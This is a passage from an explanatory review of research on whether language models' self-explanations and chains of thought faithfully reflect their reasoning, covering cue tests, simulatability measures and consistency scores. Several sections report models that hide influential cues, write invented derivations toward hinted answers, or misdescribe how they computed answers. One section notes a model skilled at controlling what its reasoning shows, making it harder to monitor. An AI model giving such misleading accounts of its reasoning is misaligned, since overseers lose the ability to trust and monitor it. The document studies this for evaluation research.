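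A model can pass this test without privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider could not get from its behaviour. Most people can tell which words make a review positive. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by imitating people well both when it classifies texts and when it explains itself. That is good enough for someone who only wants to predict the model. But the model may explain itself badly when its decisions differ from a person's, and those decisions most need explaining.

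The larger drawback is that few explanations are word lists or edited texts. Madsen and colleagues see no reason to trust free-form explanations that this kind of test cannot check.

### Turning an explanation into logic

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, tried to derive the implications of free-form explanations automatically. The task is the same inference task that Camburu and colleagues used, but with a photograph as the premise. In one example, the hypothesis is "There are people playing the piano", the answer is that the photograph contradicts it, and the explanation is that the people are playing woodwind instruments, not the piano. The method extracts the two activities and swaps one for the other, which gives "There are people playing woodwind instruments." If the explanation fits the model's behaviour,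 the model should now answer that the photograph entails the new hypothesis.

The expected answer depends on the original one:

- **Entailment.** The explanation should state that two things are the same, such as safety equipment and protective gear. Swapping them should leave the answer unchanged.
- **Contradiction.** The explanation should state that two things differ, as with the piano and the woodwinds. Swapping them should change the answer to entailment.
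- **Neither.** The explanation should state that one thing does not imply another, for example that children walking down a sidewalk are not necessarily going home from school. This gives two tests. The model should answer that the photograph entails "Two kids are walking down a sidewalk", but should remain undecided about "Two kids are going home from school".

A small language model did the extracting and rewriting, guided by 20 worked examples for each type of answer. A separate program generated the explanations, so they were not self-explanations, but the same test would work on those.

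To validate the method, Sia and colleagues asked people to write test sentences and judge the right answers. A good score should be higher for explanations where the model agreed with people about the test sentence than for those where it did not. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation between the two groups and 1 means perfect separation, the method reached 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the type of answer and the variant of the score. This was a modest improvement on two older measures, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

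Swapping phrases can easily go wrong. In an example from Sia and colleagues, a naive swap uses the explanation "A tire swing is usually installed outside" to turn the hypothesis "the boy is outside" into "the boy is a tire swing". Some errors are harder to spot. Replacing "dog" with "animal" is valid in "The dog is in the garden" but not in "No dog is in the garden", because there may be a cat. The method also assumes that the explanation gives a sufficient reason for the answer, so a true but incomplete explanation can fail.

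People do not agree about implications either. Three people judged each test sentence against its photograph. Their agreement was 0.51, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Sometimes the majority disagreed with the answer that the logical rules required. Sia and colleagues attribute this mostly to poor explanations and left those cases out of their main results. When they included the cases, the results were negative. They also cite an earlier study that found only 60% of the explanations people had written for this task were logically valid.

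*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that people often dispute whether one sentence follows from another. Such disputes limit what a test can show. If whoever derives the implications gets one in ten wrong, a model that always behaves as its explanations imply will score only about 90% on yes-or-no questions, however many tests it takes. Testers can reduce these errors by having several people derive each implication and keeping only those they agree on. But this also removes the vaguer explanations from the test, so a model that explains its hardest decisions vaguely will score higher than it should. Testers can also give up strict implication and ask an observer what they expect the model to do.

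### Planting a cue

Cue tests avoid the problem by starting from a known influence rather than the words of the explanation. The tester asks a question twice, once with a cue that points to a particular answer and once without. If the model switches to that answer when the cue is present, the cue caused the change, and the tester checks whether the explanation mentions the cue.

The best-known early experiments led to Turpin's proposal for consistency training. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the prompts put the correct option in the same position every time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their chains of thought never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed arguments for the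 wrong answers.

Later experiments used more obvious cues and models trained to reason at length. Barez and colleagues report that, in tests Anthropic researchers published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one example, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model used invented arithmetic to write a multi-step derivation that ended in 4.

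Another study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. The 39% and 59% figures are both for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate evidently depends on how the test is set up. The wording of the cues is one likely reason. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses the same six types of cue as the Anthropic researchers but words some of them more explicitly. For example, the professor in one cue is from Stanford and calls the answer well established, and the cue about a leaked answer key tells the model to use the information. Such wording may make a model change its answer more often and mention the cue in more of its explanations. Mention rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

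Cue tests still raise the question of what an explanation implies. Under the strict rule of entailment, an explanation that omits the professor implies nothing about the professor. The test relies on readers taking a complete-looking argument to be the reason for the answer, and therefore expecting the same answer without the cue. Most readers probably do this, but that doesn't settle whether the omission makes the explanation unfaithful.

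### When models stop following cues

A cue test can use only questions on which the cue changes the answer, and these have become rarer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's pre-release testing, acknowledged that the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. The company's best earlier evaluations had relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models, so their results were no longer meaningful.

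The loss of data is severe. If a cue changes 1% of the answers to 1,000 questions, the tester has only ten explanations to examine. If five of them mention the cue, the true mention rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%. The ten questions are also unlikely to be typical, because a cue probably changes low-confidence answers most easily.

Anthropic still expected Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. Its staff had reviewed a large amount of data from late in training and a smaller number of test transcripts, and had found no reasoning that clearly misled readers about what the model did next. This is some evidence that the model's actions match its stated plans. But reading a single transcript does not show whether a different input would have changed the answer, so this kind of review can easily miss hidden influences.

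Later documents do not seem to have filled the gap. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, lists a section on reasoning faithfulness in its table of contents. In a risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in any frontier model to give a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. The September card does report that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can keep a subject out of its reasoning when asked to, a tester can conclude less from the subject's absence.

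The decline affects only tests that use a hint to sway the model's answer. Siegel and colleagues instead insert ordinary words into a text and check whether explanations mention the ones that change the answer. Swapping the men and women in the car dilemma also exposed an inconsistency without a hint. These edits take more work because the tester has to find one that changes the answer. But they may stay informative for longer, particularly if developers start training models to mention hints. A model trained that way could do well on hint tests without mentioning other influences any more often.

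### What an unmentioned cue proves

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They want people to keep using chains of thought, which often improve answers and help people work with models, but not to treat them as explanations without further checks. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, 17 of 27 did.

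Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes of the answer. Reasoning that omits a decisive cue fails the last condition. They doubt that current models can meet even this standard, which doesn't require a record of every internal computation. An LLM processes information along many routes at once, and a chain of thought, as a single sequence of steps, may describe only one of them.

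Some of their evidence does not involve cues. In one example, a model working out the perimeter of a triangle writes that the longest side is 16 instead of 13, then later adds 13 without mentioning the correction. The written steps would have led to a different total, so something else must have produced the answer. In another case, researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined something like a memorised table of approximate sums with a more exact calculation. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It gave this explanation after answering, so the example shows that models can misdescribe their own workings but is weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer.

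Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Every explanation in words leaves something out, and an omission is different from a falsehood. They argue that failing to mention a cue does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, but they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models from Meta and Google. The cue was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, or black squares next to the favoured option. In at least 80% of the cases where a cue changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the cue. They then examined those cases in three further ways.

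First, they tested whether the answer depended on the written reasoning at all. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. They also altered the models to "unlearn" single steps of the reasoning. For one of the Llama models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test was possible. Much of the reasoning that fails a cue test therefore passes other kinds of test.

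Second, they generated 128 responses to each question, to see whether the cue would come up eventually. Suppose that n of the responses switch to the cued answer and that c of those mention the cue. The probability that at least one of k responses drawn from the n will mention it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's opinion and k = 16, this came close to 0.9 for Google's Gemma model but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two cues it hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness, which more attempts can remedy.

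This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. But a user normally reads only one response, so 87% of users would see no mention. Zaman and Srivastava answer the objection that they are picking out the few good explanations by arguing that chance would have produced similar growth for every cue. But the curves for the metadata and the squares would stay nearly flat if each response had almost no chance of mentioning those cues. The experiment also gave the models more attempts rather than more room in each one, so it tests only indirectly whether short explanations leave the cue out for lack of space.

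Their third experiment separates two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. It may act directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let p(input, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the cued answer after reading a particular input and a particular piece of reasoning. The two effects are:

- **Direct effect:** p(input with cue, original reasoning) − p(original input, original reasoning).
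- **Indirect effect:** p(original input, reasoning written with the cue) − p(original input, original reasoning).

To measure the indirect effect, the experimenters remove the cue but keep the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present. If the probability of the cued answer is 10% with the reasoning written without the cue and 40% with the reasoning written with it, the text alone added 30 percentage points. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. They suggest that a cue that gives away the answer encourages the model to justify it after the fact.

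Results for two larger models were broadly similar but varied more. On one set of questions, the share of explanations that left out the cue fell to 65%. For all three cues, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B, which reasons at length, was more likely to mention the cue at least once when it had more attempts. But with the metadata cue, its reasoning made the cued answer less likely.

These results are harder to interpret because Zaman and Srivastava used an unreliable judge, another language model, to decide whether each piece of reasoning mentioned the cue. According to their own annotations, only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine, and it found only 31% of the genuine ones. These errors largely cancel out in the overall rate, since the judge reported about 86 mentions for every 100 that existed, but it often put individual explanations in the wrong group. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated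 the tests with the dots and the unlearning on explanations that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it separately. Both want tests that show whether the written reasoning affects the answer, and the experiments support Zaman and Srivastava in that the reasoning did affect the answer in many of these cases. But reasoning can affect an answer and still mislead the reader about where the answer came from. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for option B, and the case then leads it to choose B. Deleting the case would change the answer, so the reasoning passes the causal tests. But someone who reads the case will expect the model to choose B even without the professor's opinion, and a single run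 without that opinion will show that it does not.

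## Measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

Readers form expectations from explanations without doing any formal logic, and a tester can measure how good those expectations are. A simulator, who may be a person or another language model, sees how a model answered one input and predicts its answer to another. Simulatability is how often such predictions are right. To find out what the explanation contributes, the tester collects two predictions:

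1. Run the model on an input and record its answer and explanation.
2. Show the simulator the input and the answer, but not the explanation, and ask how the model will answer a counterfactual input.
3. Show the simulator the explanation as well, and ask again.
4. Run the model on the counterfactual input and mark both predictions.

The comparison matters because simulators often guess right without an explanation. If the bank's model rejects an applicant who earns 24,000, most people will expect it to reject a similar applicant who earns 20,000, whatever the explanation.

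### Early tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments to isolate the effect of explanations in this way. They asked 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the answers of small neural networks that judged film reviews or guessed from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The explanations came from five automatic methods, not from the networks' own words. One listed the words or facts that carried the most weight, and another showed a similar case. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that participants could not do well just by giving the correct answer or repeating the network's first answer.

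Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the answers to counterfactual inputs. Showing a similar case raised this by about 10 points. The other four methods raised it by 2 to 7 points, but these gains could have been due to chance. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, and these ratings did not predict whether they would get the next answer right, though the sample was too small to rule out a weak link.

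To predict a model's output on a new input, a simulator needs an explanation that covers that input. In one example, a network judged a review that began "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. The counterfactual review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the network judged it negative. The explanation didn't help predict this judgment because it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

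Later that year, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied explanations in ordinary language and used a language model as the simulator. The simulator had to predict the answer that the explanation was about, so an explanation could give the answer away. For example, "You are likely to be exhausted" strongly suggests that the answer was "exhaustion". They estimated that explanations written by people gave the answer away 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another. They did not consider this a fault, but it makes it hard to tell whether the rest of the explanation is informative.

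Their solution was to divide the explanations into two groups. An explanation is "leaking" if the simulator can get the answer from it without seeing the question. In each group, they measured how much accuracy rose when the simulator saw the explanation as well as the question, and then gave the groups equal weight:

Leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (rise for leaking explanations + rise for the others)

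Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10. The plain average is a rise of 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5. In practice, the simulator predicted 94% of one system's answers correctly when given its explanations, but the system's adjusted score was −15.8 points because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator.

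Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 examples. Their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with the language model's (0.29). An explanation that helped or confused the language model often made no difference to a person.

### Precision and generality

Asking about a different input largely avoids the leakage problem, since an explanation of one answer seldom states the answer to another question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues used this approach to test how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their own answers. For each explanation, the two models wrote up to ten further questions, and the researchers kept those that the explanation implied an answer to. They calculated precision (the consistency score defined earlier) and generality (1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions).

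One of their measures of similarity is the number of words two questions share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to". Suppose GPT-4's explanation about the BLT implies answers to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" and "Does Morocco import bacon?" The first two share three of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. The third shares none with either. The average over the three pairs is about 0.17, and generality is one minus that, or 0.83. The score measures how varied the questions are, not how many there are.

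On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's had about 77%. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected, so the test could detect bad explanations. Precision was unrelated to generality, so an explanation that applies to many cases is no more likely to be right about them.

But precision does not show how much an explanation helps, because the simulators never made predictions without one. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the further questions were about as hard, a well-informed simulator could have come close to 80% precision by always predicting the correct answer.

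### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues revived the comparison and applied it to 18 models, including some of the strongest available when they ran the experiments in January 2026. They used seven sets of questions, six about predictions and one about dilemmas for self-driving cars. In the prediction sets, the models had to predict whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer will return, whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether a bank's customer will open a term deposit. Each of the seven sets supplied 1,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual. In the six prediction sets, the counterfactual was another record from the same data that differed in at most two facts. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as simulators, and the results are averages over all five.

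The measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

It is the share of the simulators' errors that the explanations remove. For GPT-5.2, the simulators were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them:

(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

Errors therefore fell from 275 to about 180 in every 1,000 predictions, a reduction of 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean no errors remained, and a negative NSG would mean the explanations added errors.

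| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

The division reverses the order of the two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy by slightly more points, but Gemini 3 Flash's removed a larger share of the errors because there were fewer errors to begin with. The division also makes the score unstable when simulators do well without explanations. If they are already right 98% of the time, a one-point rise gives an NSG of 50%.

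NSG is also a net figure, so explanations that corrected 150 of GPT-5.2's 275 errors but introduced 55 new ones would get the same score as explanations that corrected 95 and introduced none.

All 18 models had a positive overall score, from 11% to 37%. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models always scored higher, but the proprietary models showed no such pattern. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a reward in training.

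NSG varied widely between subjects. Across all models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where its explanations increased the simulators' errors by almost a third. A good overall score therefore does not guarantee that a model's explanations will help on a particular subject.

### Explanations that mislead every simulator

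Mayne and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The car dilemma that revealed GPT-5.2's inconsistency is one of these cases. The men were inside the car, which would hit a barrier if it continued, and the women were crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation was that staying on course is generally better than swerving and that pedestrians deserve special protection. The explanation did not mention gender, and both reasons apply equally after the genders are swapped, so every simulator wrongly predicted that the model would continue again.

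In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. The counterfactual was a black, divorced woman with the same job, age, education and hours. The simulators expected another yes, but the model answered no. Its explanation had discussed the pay gap between men and women at length without mentioning race or marital status. Because both changed at once, the test does not show which one mattered.

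Such cases do not seem to reflect a general tendency to hide the use of race or sex. On the income questions, simulators were no more likely to be misled when race, sex or age changed than when it stayed the same. On the cancer questions, all five simulators were wrong 1.83 times as often when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Tumour severity affected the models' answers most, but changing it did not affect how often explanations misled the simulators. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble putting technical judgements into words.

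The figure of 5% to 15% includes cases in which the explanation merely failed to correct a simulator's mistake, because the definition does not require that the simulators would have been right without the explanation. Chance also affects the figure, because each model answered each question only once. To estimate how much, Mayne and colleagues reran two models many times and calculated how well a simulator could score if it always knew the model's most likely answer. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the remaining errors were not due to randomness.

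A single run also cannot test a model's claim that it chose arbitrarily. In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option arbitrarily. If that is true, its answers should vary across repeated runs.

### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a simulator, whether or not it came from the model being predicted. For example, an essay on the causes of heart disease could help someone predict how any competent model will judge a patient. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used only the three strongest models from each family.

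| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having only just joined the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's focused on her pay being low for her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its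 own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, which other researchers have tested more directly. The advantage is small, since the table shows that another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what helped the simulators was therefore not specific to the model they were predicting.

The advantage also doesn't have to come from a model observing its own reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in a summary of the paper that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. Even more simply, if a model has learned that short service makes people likely to leave, this belief can shape both its prediction and its explanation, and the two will match without any self-knowledge.

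### How the choice of counterfactuals can spoil the measure

Every score of this kind depends on which counterfactual inputs the tester picks. Mayne and colleagues describe three ways earlier studies went wrong.

Many tests change one input at a time, so they miss reasons that work only in combination. Suppose a bank's model rejects only applicants who are both under 25 and self-employed. It approves a salaried applicant aged 40 and explains that neither age nor type of employment matters. Changing either fact alone leaves the approval in place, so the false explanation passes unless the test changes both together.

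**Edited inputs can be incoherent.** Inserting random words or changing one fact in isolation can produce cases that make no sense. Mayne and colleagues used one earlier method and got a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and a car dilemma in which crashing into a barrier would kill people crossing the road and spare those inside the car. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it answers real ones. Hase and Bansal had accepted odd inputs in their own tests, such as a review reading "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". They argued that a model will handle these inputs somehow and that its behaviour on them is still of interest. That argument is reasonable when the aim is to find faults, but less so when the aim is to learn how far users can rely on explanations.

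**The questions test knowledge of the world.** In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a model compares weights and answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The simulator can tell that the model will compare weights again, but also needs to know what weight the model will assign to a dollar bill. The simulator may therefore make a wrong prediction for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

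Choosing a neighbouring record from existing data partly addresses all three problems. Two facts can change together, the combination usually occurs in the data, and the question stays close to the original. That closeness matters, since the NSG of the model Mayne and colleagues tested fell steadily as they increased the maximum number of differing facts from one to five.

One drawback of this approach is that it works best on cases that come as tables of facts, unlike most questions people ask a chatbot. When Mayne and colleagues had a language model write the counterfactuals for questions about social stereotypes, NSG was only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. They don't know whether the subject or the use of model-written counterfactuals was responsible. Well-known datasets can also be familiar to the models. In four explanations out of more than 145,000, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned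 that the questions came from a public diabetes dataset.

### People as simulators

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as simulators, though in their summary they describe NSG as a measure of whether explanations help people predict a model. The evidence from people is much less encouraging.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. By the formula above, that is an NSG of about 5%, less than half the lowest score in Mayne and colleagues' study. The gain was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. But the explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

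The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that clearly covered the next question. They did not help when the next question changed a condition the explanation had not covered, and sometimes they were distracting. One volunteer read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that was persuasive but not informative.

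The kind of counterfactual affected volunteers' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Some questions introduced a hypothetical, such as whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. Without explanations, volunteers were right on only 36% of these, which is worse than guessing. They were right on 82% of questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some", so an explanation could add little. Using only one of these types would have given a very different estimate of how predictable GPT-4 is.

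Hong and Roth also used two language models as simulators, and the gains looked much larger for these. Accuracy rose by about 30 points on average for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. Much of this comes from the scoring, because the language models could decline to predict, which counted as an error, while the volunteers had to guess.

On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 made a prediction 57% of the time without explanations and 91% of the time with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to predict, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain half as large. That is still far more than the one point volunteers gained on questions of the same type.

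Using language models in place of people is therefore risky. In this study, the language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But their annotators had passed an exam and judged only what an explanation strictly implied, which leaves less room for disagreement than an open guess.

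Mayne and colleagues cite Hong and Roth's results as positive, which is accurate for the language models. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that people in general gain less from explanations. GPT-4 is much older than most of the models Mayne and colleagues tested. General knowledge questions also depend more on what the simulator already knows, while a patient's record contains most of the relevant facts. Giving people the medical and business questions would show which difference matters most.

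### Which kinds of explanation help most

Researchers also disagree about whether a chain of thought helps a simulator more than other explanations do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, and neither did Hong and Roth with their two language models. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models addressed to the user were consistently more useful than the models' private reasoning.

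In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found the opposite. They gave three small models a passage and a question about it. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, then had to predict the model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most affected the answer.

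| What the simulator saw | Rise in exact predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence was several times as useful as a fluent rewrite of the attribution.

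The task probably explains why chains of thought did so well here. Both questions concern the same passage, so reasoning about one may contain facts that answer the other. In one example, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which was enough for the simulator to predict that the model would decline to give a founding date for the Eastern one. To measure how much of the benefit came from such general information, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict the other models' answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised exact predictions by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3.

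In Mayne and colleagues' questions, by contrast, a simulator predicting how a model will judge another patient mainly needs to know which facts the model weighs most heavily. Their prompt asked for an explanation that included a list of the most important factors, and the resulting explanations averaged 135 words. The private reasoning averaged 722 words and had no such list. The post-hoc explanations in the passage study were short justifications of a single answer, which gave a simulator little to apply to the next question. An explanation helps most when it contains the information needed for the next prediction, and these results do not show that one kind is always best.

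Some of the useful information in a chain of thought may not be readable. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) trained programs to predict a model's behaviour from one piece of its reasoning. One program estimated how likely the model was to give the same answer again, and another estimated how much removing each part of the question would change the answer. Both learned from ten runs of the model on each version of a question. They predicted better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from reading the same text, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

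A low simulatability score shows that a reader could not use the explanation to predict the model, but the explanation may still contain the necessary information. Programs that start as copies of the model and are used to predict it are a poor substitute for explanations that an outsider can check. Building one requires the model's weights, and its predictions come without reasons that a refused applicant could dispute.

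## Checking whether an explanation supports the answer it comes with

The tests so far compare a model's behaviour on different inputs. Narrower tests need only the original question. They can check whether an explanation favours the model's answer over the opposite answer, or whether it draws on the same words in the input as the answer does.

GPT-4's explanations for the hotel review favoured neither verdict, because both explanations cited the same positive language. Zhao and Daumé's PEX (prediction-explanation consistency) score measures how well an explanation distinguishes between the two verdicts.

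### Weight of evidence

PEX extends the weight of evidence, an old statistical idea that Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted to machine learning. The odds of a hypothesis h are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The weight of a piece of evidence e is the logarithm of the factor by which e changes those odds:

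weight = log [odds(h given e) / odds(h)]

Bayes' rule gives a second way to write this. It states that P(h given e) = P(e given h) × P(h) / P(e), and the same holds for "not h". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(e) and leaves

odds(h given e) = odds(h) × P(e given h) / P(e given not h)

so the weight also equals log [P(e given h) / P(e given not h)]. For example, if a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight is log 2, or about 0.69. It follows that a fever is twice as likely in a patient with flu as in one without. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means that the evidence fits both possibilities equally well.

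In PEX, the hypothesis is the model's answer and the evidence is its explanation. One could compare how likely the model is to write the explanation when asked to justify its answer and when asked to justify the opposite. But the probability of a long text is hard to estimate and depends on its length, so Zhao and Daumé used the other form:

PEX = log [odds of the answer given the review and the explanation / odds given the review alone]

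Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a hotel review is deceptive, which is odds of 4 to 1. The table shows how different explanations might change that figure. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Explanation added to the review | Probability of "deceptive" | Odds | PEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It uses a lot of positive language" | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| "It describes a broken mirror in the bathroom" | 50% | 1 | −1.39 |
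| "It praises a pool that the hotel does not have" | 97% | 32.3 | 2.09 |

Zhao and Daumé count an explanation as inconsistent if its score is below 0 and consistent if its score is above 2, which means that the explanation multiplied the odds by more than about 7.

The researchers tested three small models on genuine and fake reviews from TripAdvisor and Amazon. The models could hardly tell the two apart at first, so the researchers trained them on labelled reviews before asking for explanations. An explanation got a negative score if it made the model less sure of the answer it was supposed to justify. This happened with 61.7% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75.4% from Llama 2 and 85.6% from Mistral.

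These figures may overstate the problem. The models were trained to judge reviews without explanations attached, and adding unfamiliar text can lower a very high probability regardless of its content. If a model gives its verdict a probability of 99.9% without an explanation and 99% with one, the PEX score is about −2.3, although the verdict is the same and its probability is still very high. Scoring irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the explanations themselves.

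The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Zhao and Daumé calculated them with three different wordings and call the results relatively robust. In the worst case, however, the correlation between Mistral's scores under two wordings was only 0.21 to 0.33. This means the two sets of scores ranked a pair of explanations in the same order only about 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

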